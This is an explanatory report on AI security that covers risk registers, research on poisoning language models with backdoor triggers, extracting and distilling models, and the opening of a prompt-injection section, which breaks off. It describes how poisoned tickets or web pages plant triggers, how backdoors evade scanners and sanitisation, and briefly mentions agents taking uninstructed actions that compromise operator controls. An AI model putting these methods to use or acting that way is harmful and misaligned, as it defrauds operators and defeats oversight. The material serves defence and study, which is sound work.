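No test can cover every strategy, so the company has to rely on the best attackers it can hire. If they run 300 independent campaigns of 20 emails and none succeeds, the company can be about 95% confident that campaigns of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. This result doesn't cover strategies the testers didn't think of. The company should also repeat the test with attackers who have read the system prompt and the filter's rules, because the prompt may leak and a former employee may remember the rules.

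### The same threat in a risk register

Most organisations record threats in a risk register, which lists what could go wrong and gives the estimated likelihood and impact, a response and an owner for each risk. The NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) recommends feeding technology risk registers into a risk profile for the whole enterprise, so that senior managers can weigh these risks against others.

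For the support desk, the entry might be "refund fraud through manipulated emails". Suppose the company expects 500 such emails a year, one in ten succeeds, and the average loss is €60. The expected loss is €3,000 a year. Paying an employee €40,000 to check every refund would cost far more than it saved, so the company might accept the risk, even though a 10% success rate per email is far higher than the claim in the threat model allows.

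| | Formal threat model | Risk register |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One system under one defined attack | One possible loss to the organisation, whatever its cause |
| Attacker | Fixed goal, knowledge and limits; assumed to use the best strategy available | A broad group, such as fraudsters, with an estimate of how often they try |
| Measure of success | Share of 20-email campaigns that obtain an undue refund | Expected yearly loss, compared with what managers will accept |
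| Cost | Limits on the attacker's emails or computing time; the defender's budget is usually missing | Price of controls, staff time and lost business |
| Responsibility | Nobody | A named owner, such as the head of customer service |
| Validity over time | The tested version of the system, against attacks known at the time | Until the next review, if the estimates still hold |

The threat model shows weaknesses that an average hides. The figure of 500 emails is based on last year, but the company might receive 20,000 if somebody publishes a wording that works. At the same success rate and average loss, the yearly loss would be €120,000. If a register lists likelihood only as "medium", the owner cannot use it to anticipate this increase, and no test result could prove the label wrong.

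The register covers losses that involve no clever input. An engineer could copy the fine-tuned weights before leaving for a competitor, the hosting provider could go bankrupt, or the assistant could pay undue refunds without anyone having tried to manipulate it. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the definition excludes the results of prompt injection. A threat model that begins with an attacker cannot include uninstructed actions, but a register can list them next to fraud and assign someone responsibility for them.

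The two forms work better together if the register's owner records the measured success rate separately from the expected number of attempts, and notes which version of the assistant the testers attacked and how much they knew. The owner would then know to measure the success rate again after a change of model or filter, and to update the number of attempts after a jump in suspicious emails.

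## Experiments on data and model poisoning

Tests of the finished support assistant measure what an attacker can do to a trained model, but poisoning happens during training. A fraudster who got the right tickets into last year's training data might need only one email to exploit the assistant this year.

### How poison gets in and what training does with it

An attacker can reach the training process by four routes:

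- **Web crawls.** Suppliers train base models on text from a very large number of web pages. Anyone can add to that text by publishing a page, editing a wiki or leaving a comment.
- **User feedback.** Some companies retrain on conversations, or on the ratings that users give to answers, so users partly write the training data.
- **Fine-tuning sets.** These are much smaller and often come from contractors or from archives such as the support desk's tickets.
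- **Pre-trained components.** The attacker alters a model and publishes it, and a company builds on it without ever seeing any poisoned data.

During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the text that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more likely. It treats poisoned examples the same way. Suppose 90 past tickets contain the phrase "greetings from the lighthouse" and all of them ended in a refund. Each ticket strengthens the link between the phrase and a refund, and almost nothing in the clean data weakens it because genuine customers never use the phrase. The result is a backdoor, in which the phrase triggers a refund but the model still handles all other emails normally.

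General damage is harder to cause with a few examples. An attacker who wants the assistant to answer everyone badly has to compete with thousands of clean examples that teach it to answer well. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ roughly followed a power law:

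Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a vary with model size and training time. Because the damage depends on the share, an attacker needs roughly ten times as much poisoned data to do the same damage when the dataset is ten times as large.

Researchers write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem with two levels:

choose D_p, with at most n examples, to minimise A(θ*)

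where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ, D_c ∪ D_p)

D_c is the clean data, D_p the poisoned data, θ the model's weights and L the ordinary training loss. The lower line describes an honest developer, who trains on all the data and gets the weights θ*. The upper line describes the attacker, who can't set the weights directly and has to find data that makes the developer's training produce the weights the attacker wants.

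The function A measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's aim. For a backdoor, A is the model's error on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's chosen output, plus its error on ordinary inputs, measured against the correct output. Including ordinary inputs keeps the backdoor hidden. An attacker who wants general damage instead tries to make the error on ordinary inputs as large as possible.

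Solving the problem exactly would mean training a new model for every candidate set of poison. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) distinguishes attacks that work on this two-level problem from simpler ones, such as flipping labels. The main experiments on language models also use a simpler method, in which researchers write the poison from a template or have another model write it, then train on it and measure the result. A better-optimised attack might need fewer documents than the researchers report.

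### Buying part of a dataset

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could get data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied ten image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, so each user had to download the images from those addresses. Some of the domains had expired since the maintainers compiled the lists. Anyone who bought one could serve different images to everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards.

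Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, that is roughly 40,000 images. They bought some of the domains that had hosted images, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. A model trained on that copy gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of trials. In a second test, a safety filter classified a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The attacker in these tests could not change the captions, so the researchers picked images whose captions already suited the attack.

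Poisoning Wikipedia required a different method because moderators usually remove vandalism quickly. AI developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which are made by copying articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the edit stays in the snapshot even if a moderator removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, before allowing for account bans and limits on editing. They made no edits themselves. They also checked two of the image datasets for signs that somebody had already used the domain attack, and found none.

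### The 250-document result

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). In the main runs, they used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text.

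Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. An attack counted as successful if the trigger made the model produce gibberish while its other output stayed normal. Souly and colleagues tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three training runs for each setup. No attack succeeded with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

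Earlier work assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, used 0.1%. The table compares the two assumptions, using the average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document that Souly and colleagues report. The last row is a hypothetical larger model, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison it.

| Model | Training tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of the data |
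|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| Hypothetical larger model | 10 trillion | 6 million | 0.0000042% |

If attackers need only 250 poisoned documents regardless of the dataset's size, a larger crawl helps them because it includes more places to put those documents. Collecting more data would make developers safer if attackers instead had to poison a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%.

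Filtering is also less effective against an attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned documents than against one who needs a fixed share of the training data. If a filter removed 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to publish 25,000, which is feasible with a script. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the larger model's data would have to publish 600 million.

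Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The result held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

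The 250-document figure applies to a narrow behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data under complex conditions. The largest model in the experiment was far smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

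### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the training that follows pretraining. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the backdoor made the agent download and run a script the attacker chose.

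The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. That measure suits an attacker who gets many tries, but it overstates the backdoor's reliability on a single try. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per try would produce the same 92.7%. The poison worked much better when it described the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, than when it imitated a conversation with an agent.

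This backdoor probably needs far more than 250 documents. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, a single training run with 0.1% of the data poisoned gave a success rate of 20.0% on the same 32-try measure. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the earlier study, the rate was 1.4%. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment can't show whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data.

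Another team examined how an attacker might get the documents into a crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated posting comments on web pages and followed them through a public pipeline for preparing training data:

- 3.4% of the sampled pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments on those pages survived the extraction of plain text.
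- 5.5% of the pages with extracted comments passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. To get 250 pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,300 would have a comment section. However, the comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the poisoned documents in the 2025 study, so 250 of them might not be enough.

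Graf and colleagues also tested poisoned data that favoured one brand over another without needing a trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised the preference for the attacker's brand by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. Larger models generally lost more of this effect, whereas the agents' backdoor became stronger with size. One possible reason is that ordinary conversations can correct a general preference, but clean training data never contains the trigger and so never corrects a backdoor. Neither team tested this explanation.

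A small number of poisoned examples can also be enough to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used 24,500 fine-tuning examples, including 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, made the attack work on more than 90% of prompts containing the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a later round of training on clean human-preference data deactivated the backdoor.

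### What the standards' remedies stop

Provenance records show where data came from, which lets a developer remove a source once someone finds poison in it. They are less useful for finding the poison, because a record may correctly name a respected news site even though the attacker's text is in the comments below an article. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, or filtering comments separately. Many developers don't keep adequate records. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, the usual summary of a model's training and limits. Appel also found that the common documentation formats leave out security.

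Cryptographic hashes stop the expired-domain attack. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image, and the downloader discards any image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now come with such hashes. The check also discards images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files.

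A hash check cannot detect a malicious edit that was already in a Wikipedia snapshot when the hash was computed. Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include moderators' corrections. They estimated that this would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

An honest supplier can answer every question in a due-diligence form and still deliver a poisoned model, because it may not know about the backdoor. Scanning the model itself is an alternative, and the US intelligence research agency IARPA funded work on it for several years. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that statistical analysis of the weights worked best on small models, while methods that reconstruct the trigger did better on larger ones but needed much more computing power. They consider both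 approaches inadequate for today's large language models, and they found no method that reliably removes a backdoor without harming the model.

Backdoor detection is still far from solved. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested a newer scanner on 22 models. It correctly labelled four of the five backdoored models, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a company that rejected every flagged model would have rejected all 22.

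In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) had better results on two small language models, identifying part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then examined eight models trained with a penalty that worked against the detection rule. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model's weights but no longer ranked first overall, so the rule missed it.

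Data sanitisation removes crude poison much more reliably than poison that reads plausibly. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite their poisoned text, it removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every sample. They recommend auditing the trained model as well.

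General damage affects ordinary inputs, so testing before release can reveal it, but a backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues built scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never issued the malicious command without the trigger. If a trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible phrases, and a company testing a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all. Testers therefore need a method that narrows the search, such as the trigger reconstruction in IARPA's programme.

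| Remedy | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Data from sources that the developer has decided not to trust | Poison in trusted sources, including user comments and feedback |
| Checksums | Changes to web data, fine-tuning sets or model files after hashing | Anything poisoned before hashing; new user feedback |
| Supplier checks | Components from suppliers with poor practices; some known kinds of backdoor | Backdoors that the supplier and the scanner both miss |
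| Data sanitisation | Gibberish and obvious templates in crawls, feedback and fine-tuning sets | Plausible text; components that arrive already poisoned |
| Testing before release | General damage from any route | Backdoors from any route, unless testers find the trigger |

### The support assistant's tickets

The fraudster can write the customer's half of a ticket, but support staff write the reply that the model learns to imitate. The fraudster can get around this by buying goods, reporting real defects, and putting the lighthouse phrase in each message. Staff then correctly approve the refunds. Because every ticket is authentic and every decision is correct, neither a provenance record nor a review of individual tickets would reveal a problem. The attacker in the image experiment was similarly limited, controlling the pictures but not the captions, and still succeeded.

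If 90 tickets were enough, as in the fine-tuning experiment, the fraudster could send one every four days for a year. The number might be different for refunds, since that experiment paired triggers with harmful answers that the attacker had written. But a backdoor may be more likely to persist at the company. Clean preference training deactivated the backdoor in the experiment, whereas a company that fine-tunes on tickets as its last step has no later stage that could do the same.

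Checksums on the ticket archive would reveal changes to old tickets, but the fraudster only needs to add new ones. The company could make that more expensive by recording the payment account behind each ticket and training on at most three tickets per account. The fraudster would then need 30 accounts, all with real purchases. ETSI's requirement to document sources covers only public data, so the company would have to decide for itself whether to keep this record. It could also wait a few months before training on new tickets, until it has finished any fraud investigations, much as delaying a Wikipedia snapshot gives moderators time to remove malicious edits.

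Sanitisation would work better on the whole set than on single tickets, because the company could count which phrases nearly always go with refunds. If staff normally refund one claim in five, a phrase with 90 refunds out of 90 would stand out. A phrase that describes a legitimate reason for a refund, such as "arrived smashed", would stand out too, and an employee would have to tell it apart from a trigger. A fraudster who knew about the count could choose a less conspicuous trigger, such as an ordinary product name combined with a particular town.

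The company has less control over the supplier's base model. It can compare the file's hash with the supplier's, but it can't scan the weights of a model it only uses over the internet. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, because a backdoor has to produce an action whatever triggers it. If the assistant could refund each customer only once, and at most €50, without an employee's approval, the fraudster could get no more than €50 per account that way, even if the backdoor worked every time.

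## Evidence on model theft

Unlike poisoning, theft leaves the original model unchanged, so testers have nothing to find in it and the owner may learn of the theft only when a copy turns up elsewhere. Standards often use "model theft" or "model stealing" for three different things. The first is copying the file that holds the weights. The second, extraction, is sending queries to the model and using its answers to work out some of its parameters or build a close imitation of its behaviour. The third, distillation, is when a competitor trains its own model on the answers to give it similar abilities.

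| | Copying the weights | Extraction | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief gets | The whole model, free of the owner's limits and monitoring | Exact values for a small part, or a substitute that answers alike | A different model with some of the same abilities |
| Main cost | A break-in or a bribe, then computers to run the model | A few dollars to several thousand for one layer; up to a million queries or so for a substitute | Possibly millions of queries, plus training the rival |
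| Who could stop it | Security staff, hosting provider | Designers of the query interface | Staff who verify customers and look for abuse |

### Copying the weights

Training is the most expensive part of making a large model, and a thief who has the weights can skip it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens at the time. The thief also needs the architecture, the model's structure before training, but might infer it from how the weights are arranged.

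The size of frontier models gives their owners some protection. RAND puts them in the terabytes, and sending 2 terabytes at 100 megabits per second would take an intruder about 44 hours, which gives a company that watches for long transfers time to react. Smaller models are easier to steal. If the support assistant has 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, the file is 16 gigabytes and would take about 21 minutes to send over the same connection.

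RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery, wiretaps and military takeover. Only five are specific to AI, and two of those are extraction and distillation. A thief could use the other 33 to steal almost any valuable file, so an organisation's ordinary security programme matters more for preventing model theft than expertise in machine learning.

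The study became known for matching protection to the attacker. RAND built its five security levels in four steps:

1. It defined five classes of attacker by their resources. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, describes a range from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations.
2. Experts estimated how likely one operation by each class was to succeed with each route, on a scale from 1 to 5. They assumed an average technology company with only common protections.
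3. RAND placed the defences against a route in the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1.
4. It revised the levels with the experts, partly to add backup defences in case one failed.

Eight attack routes scored 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker and higher for at least one of the two strongest. A company that plans only for the three weakest classes can leave out defences against those eight routes.

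The scores come from interviews with 32 experts, workshops and published cases, and RAND did not test them by attacking laboratories. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed more about physical break-ins and state operations, many of which never become public. They also agreed that nobody could say with much confidence how feasible the AI-specific routes were. They agreed that insiders were a major risk, so the reported gap in ISO/IEC 27090 on insider threats matters especially for theft.

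ETSI's EN 304 223 requires "proportionate" protection for confidential weights but doesn't specify an attacker. A company that aims for RAND's third level has to plan for a class of attackers that includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. Managers can budget for those defenses, and an assessor can check whether they are in place. But the levels lack the numerical test of success that a formal threat model has, so a company could install every measure without knowing how often a break-in would succeed.

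RAND wanted laboratories and policymakers to share a vocabulary, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to publish policies tying safety measures to a model's capabilities. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has since extended the method to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It lists 44 routes to theft and a new set of five security levels. An insight can leak in a short conversation, which monitoring for large data transfers would not catch. RAND writes that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but this is an impression rather than an audit result. It also calls the framework descriptive, so a laboratory or its regulator still has to decide which level a model needs.

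### What ETSI requires of computing platforms

Many companies run their models on somebody else's computers, and part of the protection is then in the provider's hands. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), or TS 104 033, addresses the designers of such platforms in data centres and in edge computing, where the computers stand close to the place of use. ETSI (2026) announced it on 2 June as a baseline for platforms that host training and everyday use of models. Under its main requirements, a platform shall:

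- keep models and datasets confidential in transit and in storage
- process them in secure, isolated environments
- give each customer who shares an AI chip resources that the others cannot use
- prohibit remote access to root accounts, which have unlimited rights
- use secure boot, which checks the system's software as it starts
- log events that involve models and datasets

ETSI requires platforms to make copying harder, but it only recommends other useful measures. It recommends that platforms let each customer manage its own encryption keys and that they support decryption tied to particular hardware, so that a copied file is useless on any other machine. It also recommends that they provide a service that detects attacks made through queries, including model stealing.

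Encrypting stored weights does not protect them while the model is running, because the chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. An administrator, or an intruder who controls the operating system, could then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the model in a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system. *AI Security Priorities* counts it among the ten most important areas for work.

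In the procedure described in an annex to TS 104 033, the main processor sets up a protected environment and measures it by taking a fingerprint of what is running there. The AI chip does the same and sends its measurement to the main processor for checking. The two can then agree on a key to encrypt the traffic between them. If the owner of the weights releases the key that decrypts them only after a correct measurement, an altered environment never receives a readable model.

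Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* lists confidential computing among the framework's key mechanisms. But the annex is informative (non-binding), so a platform may isolate processing another way. A customer who wants protection from the provider's administrators should ask for confidential computing by name.

### Matching accuracy and matching behaviour

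A thief without access to the weights has to work from the model's answers. The usual method is to train a substitute model f̂ on the answers of the target model f. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, give the two common measures of how well this worked, for test inputs x with correct answers y:

accuracy = share of inputs for which f̂(x) = y

fidelity = share of inputs for which f̂(x) = f(x)

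Suppose the support assistant grants or refuses 100 refund requests and gets 90 right. Two thieves each build a copy of it. Copy A also gets 90 right, but its ten mistakes are on different requests. Copy B makes the same ten mistakes as the assistant, plus two more.

| | Correct decisions (accuracy) | Same decision as the assistant (fidelity) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 90% | 80% |
| Copy B | 88% | 98% |

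A competitor who wants a working refund assistant would prefer copy A, but a fraudster would prefer copy B because it makes the same mistakes as the real assistant. The fraudster could test thousands of wordings on the copy and send the company only the one that fooled it. Researchers measure this danger separately as transferability, the share of inputs designed to fool the copy that also fool the real assistant.

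Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, and examined the 47 on attacks against image classifiers. In some of these papers, the attacker had images from the same source as the target's training data and saw a probability for every class. In others, the attacker had no real images and saw only the predicted label. Some attackers knew the target's architecture. Few of the papers stated a threat model, and a few of those that did reported experiments run under different conditions.

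The headline results are hard to rank because the attacks start with different information. An attack that reaches 90% fidelity using only labels and unrelated pictures may be more alarming than one that reaches 95% using the original training data. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared, and that a quarter of the configurations appear in only one or two papers. This literature therefore offers little basis for setting a safe number of queries in a standard. Research on other kinds of model is too scattered for general conclusions, so the best evidence on language models comes from individual attacks.

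### How researchers recovered a final layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered exact parameters instead of training a substitute. Their attack uses the last step of a language model's calculation. Before that step, the model has reduced the whole prompt to a list of numbers, the hidden vector, whose length is called the model's width. The final layer is a table of weights W that turns the hidden vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

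scores = W × hidden vector

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. LLaMA 7B, an openly available model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Each set of 32,000 scores it produces is a mixture of the same 4,096 columns of W, so the scores can't vary freely.

A model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words shows the consequence. An attacker sends three prompts and gets these scores:

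| Prompt | "refund" | "sorry" | "thanks" | "hello" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Row C is exactly twice row A plus row B. The scores for any other prompt would also be a mixture of A and B, so the attacker can conclude that the width is 2 without seeing a hidden vector. With a real model, the attacker keeps adding prompts until new rows are just mixtures of earlier rows. For Pythia 1.4B, another open model, that happened at 2,048 prompts, which is its width.

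Computers round numbers, so a model's real answers never fit a mixture perfectly. Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions in a set of data by how much the data varies along each. The variation drops sharply after the last real direction, and the rest is rounding error. For five of the six open models tested, the method's estimate of the width was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

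The same decomposition recovers the final layer, except for an unknown change of coordinates. In the small example, rows A and B describe the same set of possible scores as the real columns of W, but the attacker can't tell which mixtures of A and B are the real columns. The layer also holds only about 2% of the weights in LLaMA 7B and 0.4% in LLaMA 65B.

No provider gave customers the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface did return log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose, a feature meant for steering the output. The attacker picks the likeliest token as a reference, R, and adds a large bias B to four other tokens so that they join it in the top five. For each of the four, the difference between the original scores z follows from the log-probabilities y:

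z(token) − z(R) = y(token) − y(R) − B

The attacker repeats this for each group of four tokens to get the whole list for one prompt. Finding the width takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs only slightly more tokens than the width. A width of 2,048 requires about 2,048 prompts with 512 queries each, or about a million queries in total.

Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on five models with OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that the width they recovered for each model was correct. The researchers did not publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

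| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers notified the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to the team's web summary, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), both companies limited queries that combine a bias with log-probabilities. This made the attack roughly ten times as expensive, but it is still possible because an attacker can adjust the biases until one token overtakes another and work out the scores from that. Providers that had never offered the bias feature, such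 as Anthropic, were not exposed.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The method probably can't reach the rest of the model, because it relies on the final layer being a plain multiplication and the earlier layers include other operations. The lesson for organisations is that whether the attack was possible depended on a minor feature of the interface.

### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

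In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, and the small model gains part of the large one's ability at a fraction of the running cost. The practice is normal, but it is disputed when the large model belongs to someone else who has forbidden this use. The technique is much the same as training a substitute model, except that a rival distilling a model wants good answers and has no reason to copy the original's mistakes.

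Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed account of large-scale distillation. In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the queries targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; rewording politically sensitive queries |
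| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which a developer can use to train a model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' queries with other customers' requests.

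These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accuses and uses the account to argue for controls on chip exports. It attributes the campaigns "with high confidence" based on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators, but publishes no logs that an outsider could check. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly or to media requests by the time it published. Anthropic also says that some industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms, but it doesn't name the partners or give their figures, so this corroboration is second-hand.

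Sources also disagree about what kind of wrong this would be. Fortune (2026) described the allegation as a violation of corporate law and asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself alleges a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

The 16 million exchanges do not show how much the rivals gained. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it did not measure the effect on any of their systems. Measuring it would mean comparing the same model trained with and without Claude's answers. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange and $10 per million tokens, the queries would have cost $320,000, though long coding sessions could cost many times more. Carlini's team wrote in 2024 that distilling a model had generally seemed no more cost-effective than training one's own, but if Anthropic's account is right, at least three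 companies have since decided that it is.

### Which controls fit which theft

The standards differ in how far they separate copying, extraction and distillation. The public outline of ISO/IEC 27090 lists "model stealing" as a single threat, and the draft prEN 18282 places theft under confidentiality attacks. NIST's outline for predictive systems includes a control against exfiltration, which is suited to copying. ETSI EN 304 223 comes closest to separating the cases, with one duty on confidential weights and another on access through external interfaces. The second duty applies to both extraction and distillation, although they call for different measures.

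| Control | Copying the weights | Extraction | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Strong, except against trusted insiders | Weak, because customers are entitled to send queries | Identity checks make accounts harder to get |
| Confidential computing | Protects weights in use | No effect | No effect |
| Rate limits | Useful on outgoing data, not on queries | Slow down a single account | Weak against many accounts |
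| Watermarking of answers | No effect | No effect on score-based attacks | May provide evidence afterwards |
| Fewer interface features | No effect | Can block a specific attack | Can withhold useful detail, such as written reasoning |

Confidential computing has no effect on queries because the answers have to leave the protected environment for the service to work.

Per-account rate limits are less effective against an attacker who controls many accounts. Suppose a provider allows each account 1,000 queries a day. Carlini and colleagues needed fewer than 4 million queries to find the width of babbage, which could take one account up to 11 years at that limit. A network of 20,000 accounts could send them all in about five hours. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer might exceed. Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting bias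 queries for each prompt, but found that the provider would have to pool all its users' queries to enforce the limit, which creates a privacy risk.

Detection therefore requires comparing accounts with each other. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few abilities, and says it has tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters used most. Such checks also burden honest customers. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers have often got past earlier systems for detecting malicious queries.

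A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider's software adds when it chooses the words of an answer. If a rival trains a model on enough watermarked answers, that model may show traces of the pattern, which the provider can use as evidence in a complaint. Rewording the answers before training can weaken the traces. Watermarking doesn't help against a thief who has the weights, because the thief can run the model on software that doesn't add the pattern.

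The support assistant's customers see only its emails, without scores or log-probabilities, so nobody can extract its final layer from them. A fraudster could still collect emails and replies to train a substitute model. Limiting automatic replies per email address would achieve little, because new addresses are free, but the company could limit them per purchase and pass further messages to an employee. It should also encrypt the fine-tuned weights in storage and let only a few people read them. RAND's levels are for models whose weights are critical to protect. A company whose model mainly contains information about its refund policy has little reason to pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service.

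## Experiments on prompt injection

A fraudster may be able to get an undue refund with one email to a support assistant, because the assistant reads whatever strangers send and can act on it. The fraudster doesn't have to poison the assistant's training data or train a copy of the model.

### From an email to a refund

An indirect injection could take this course:

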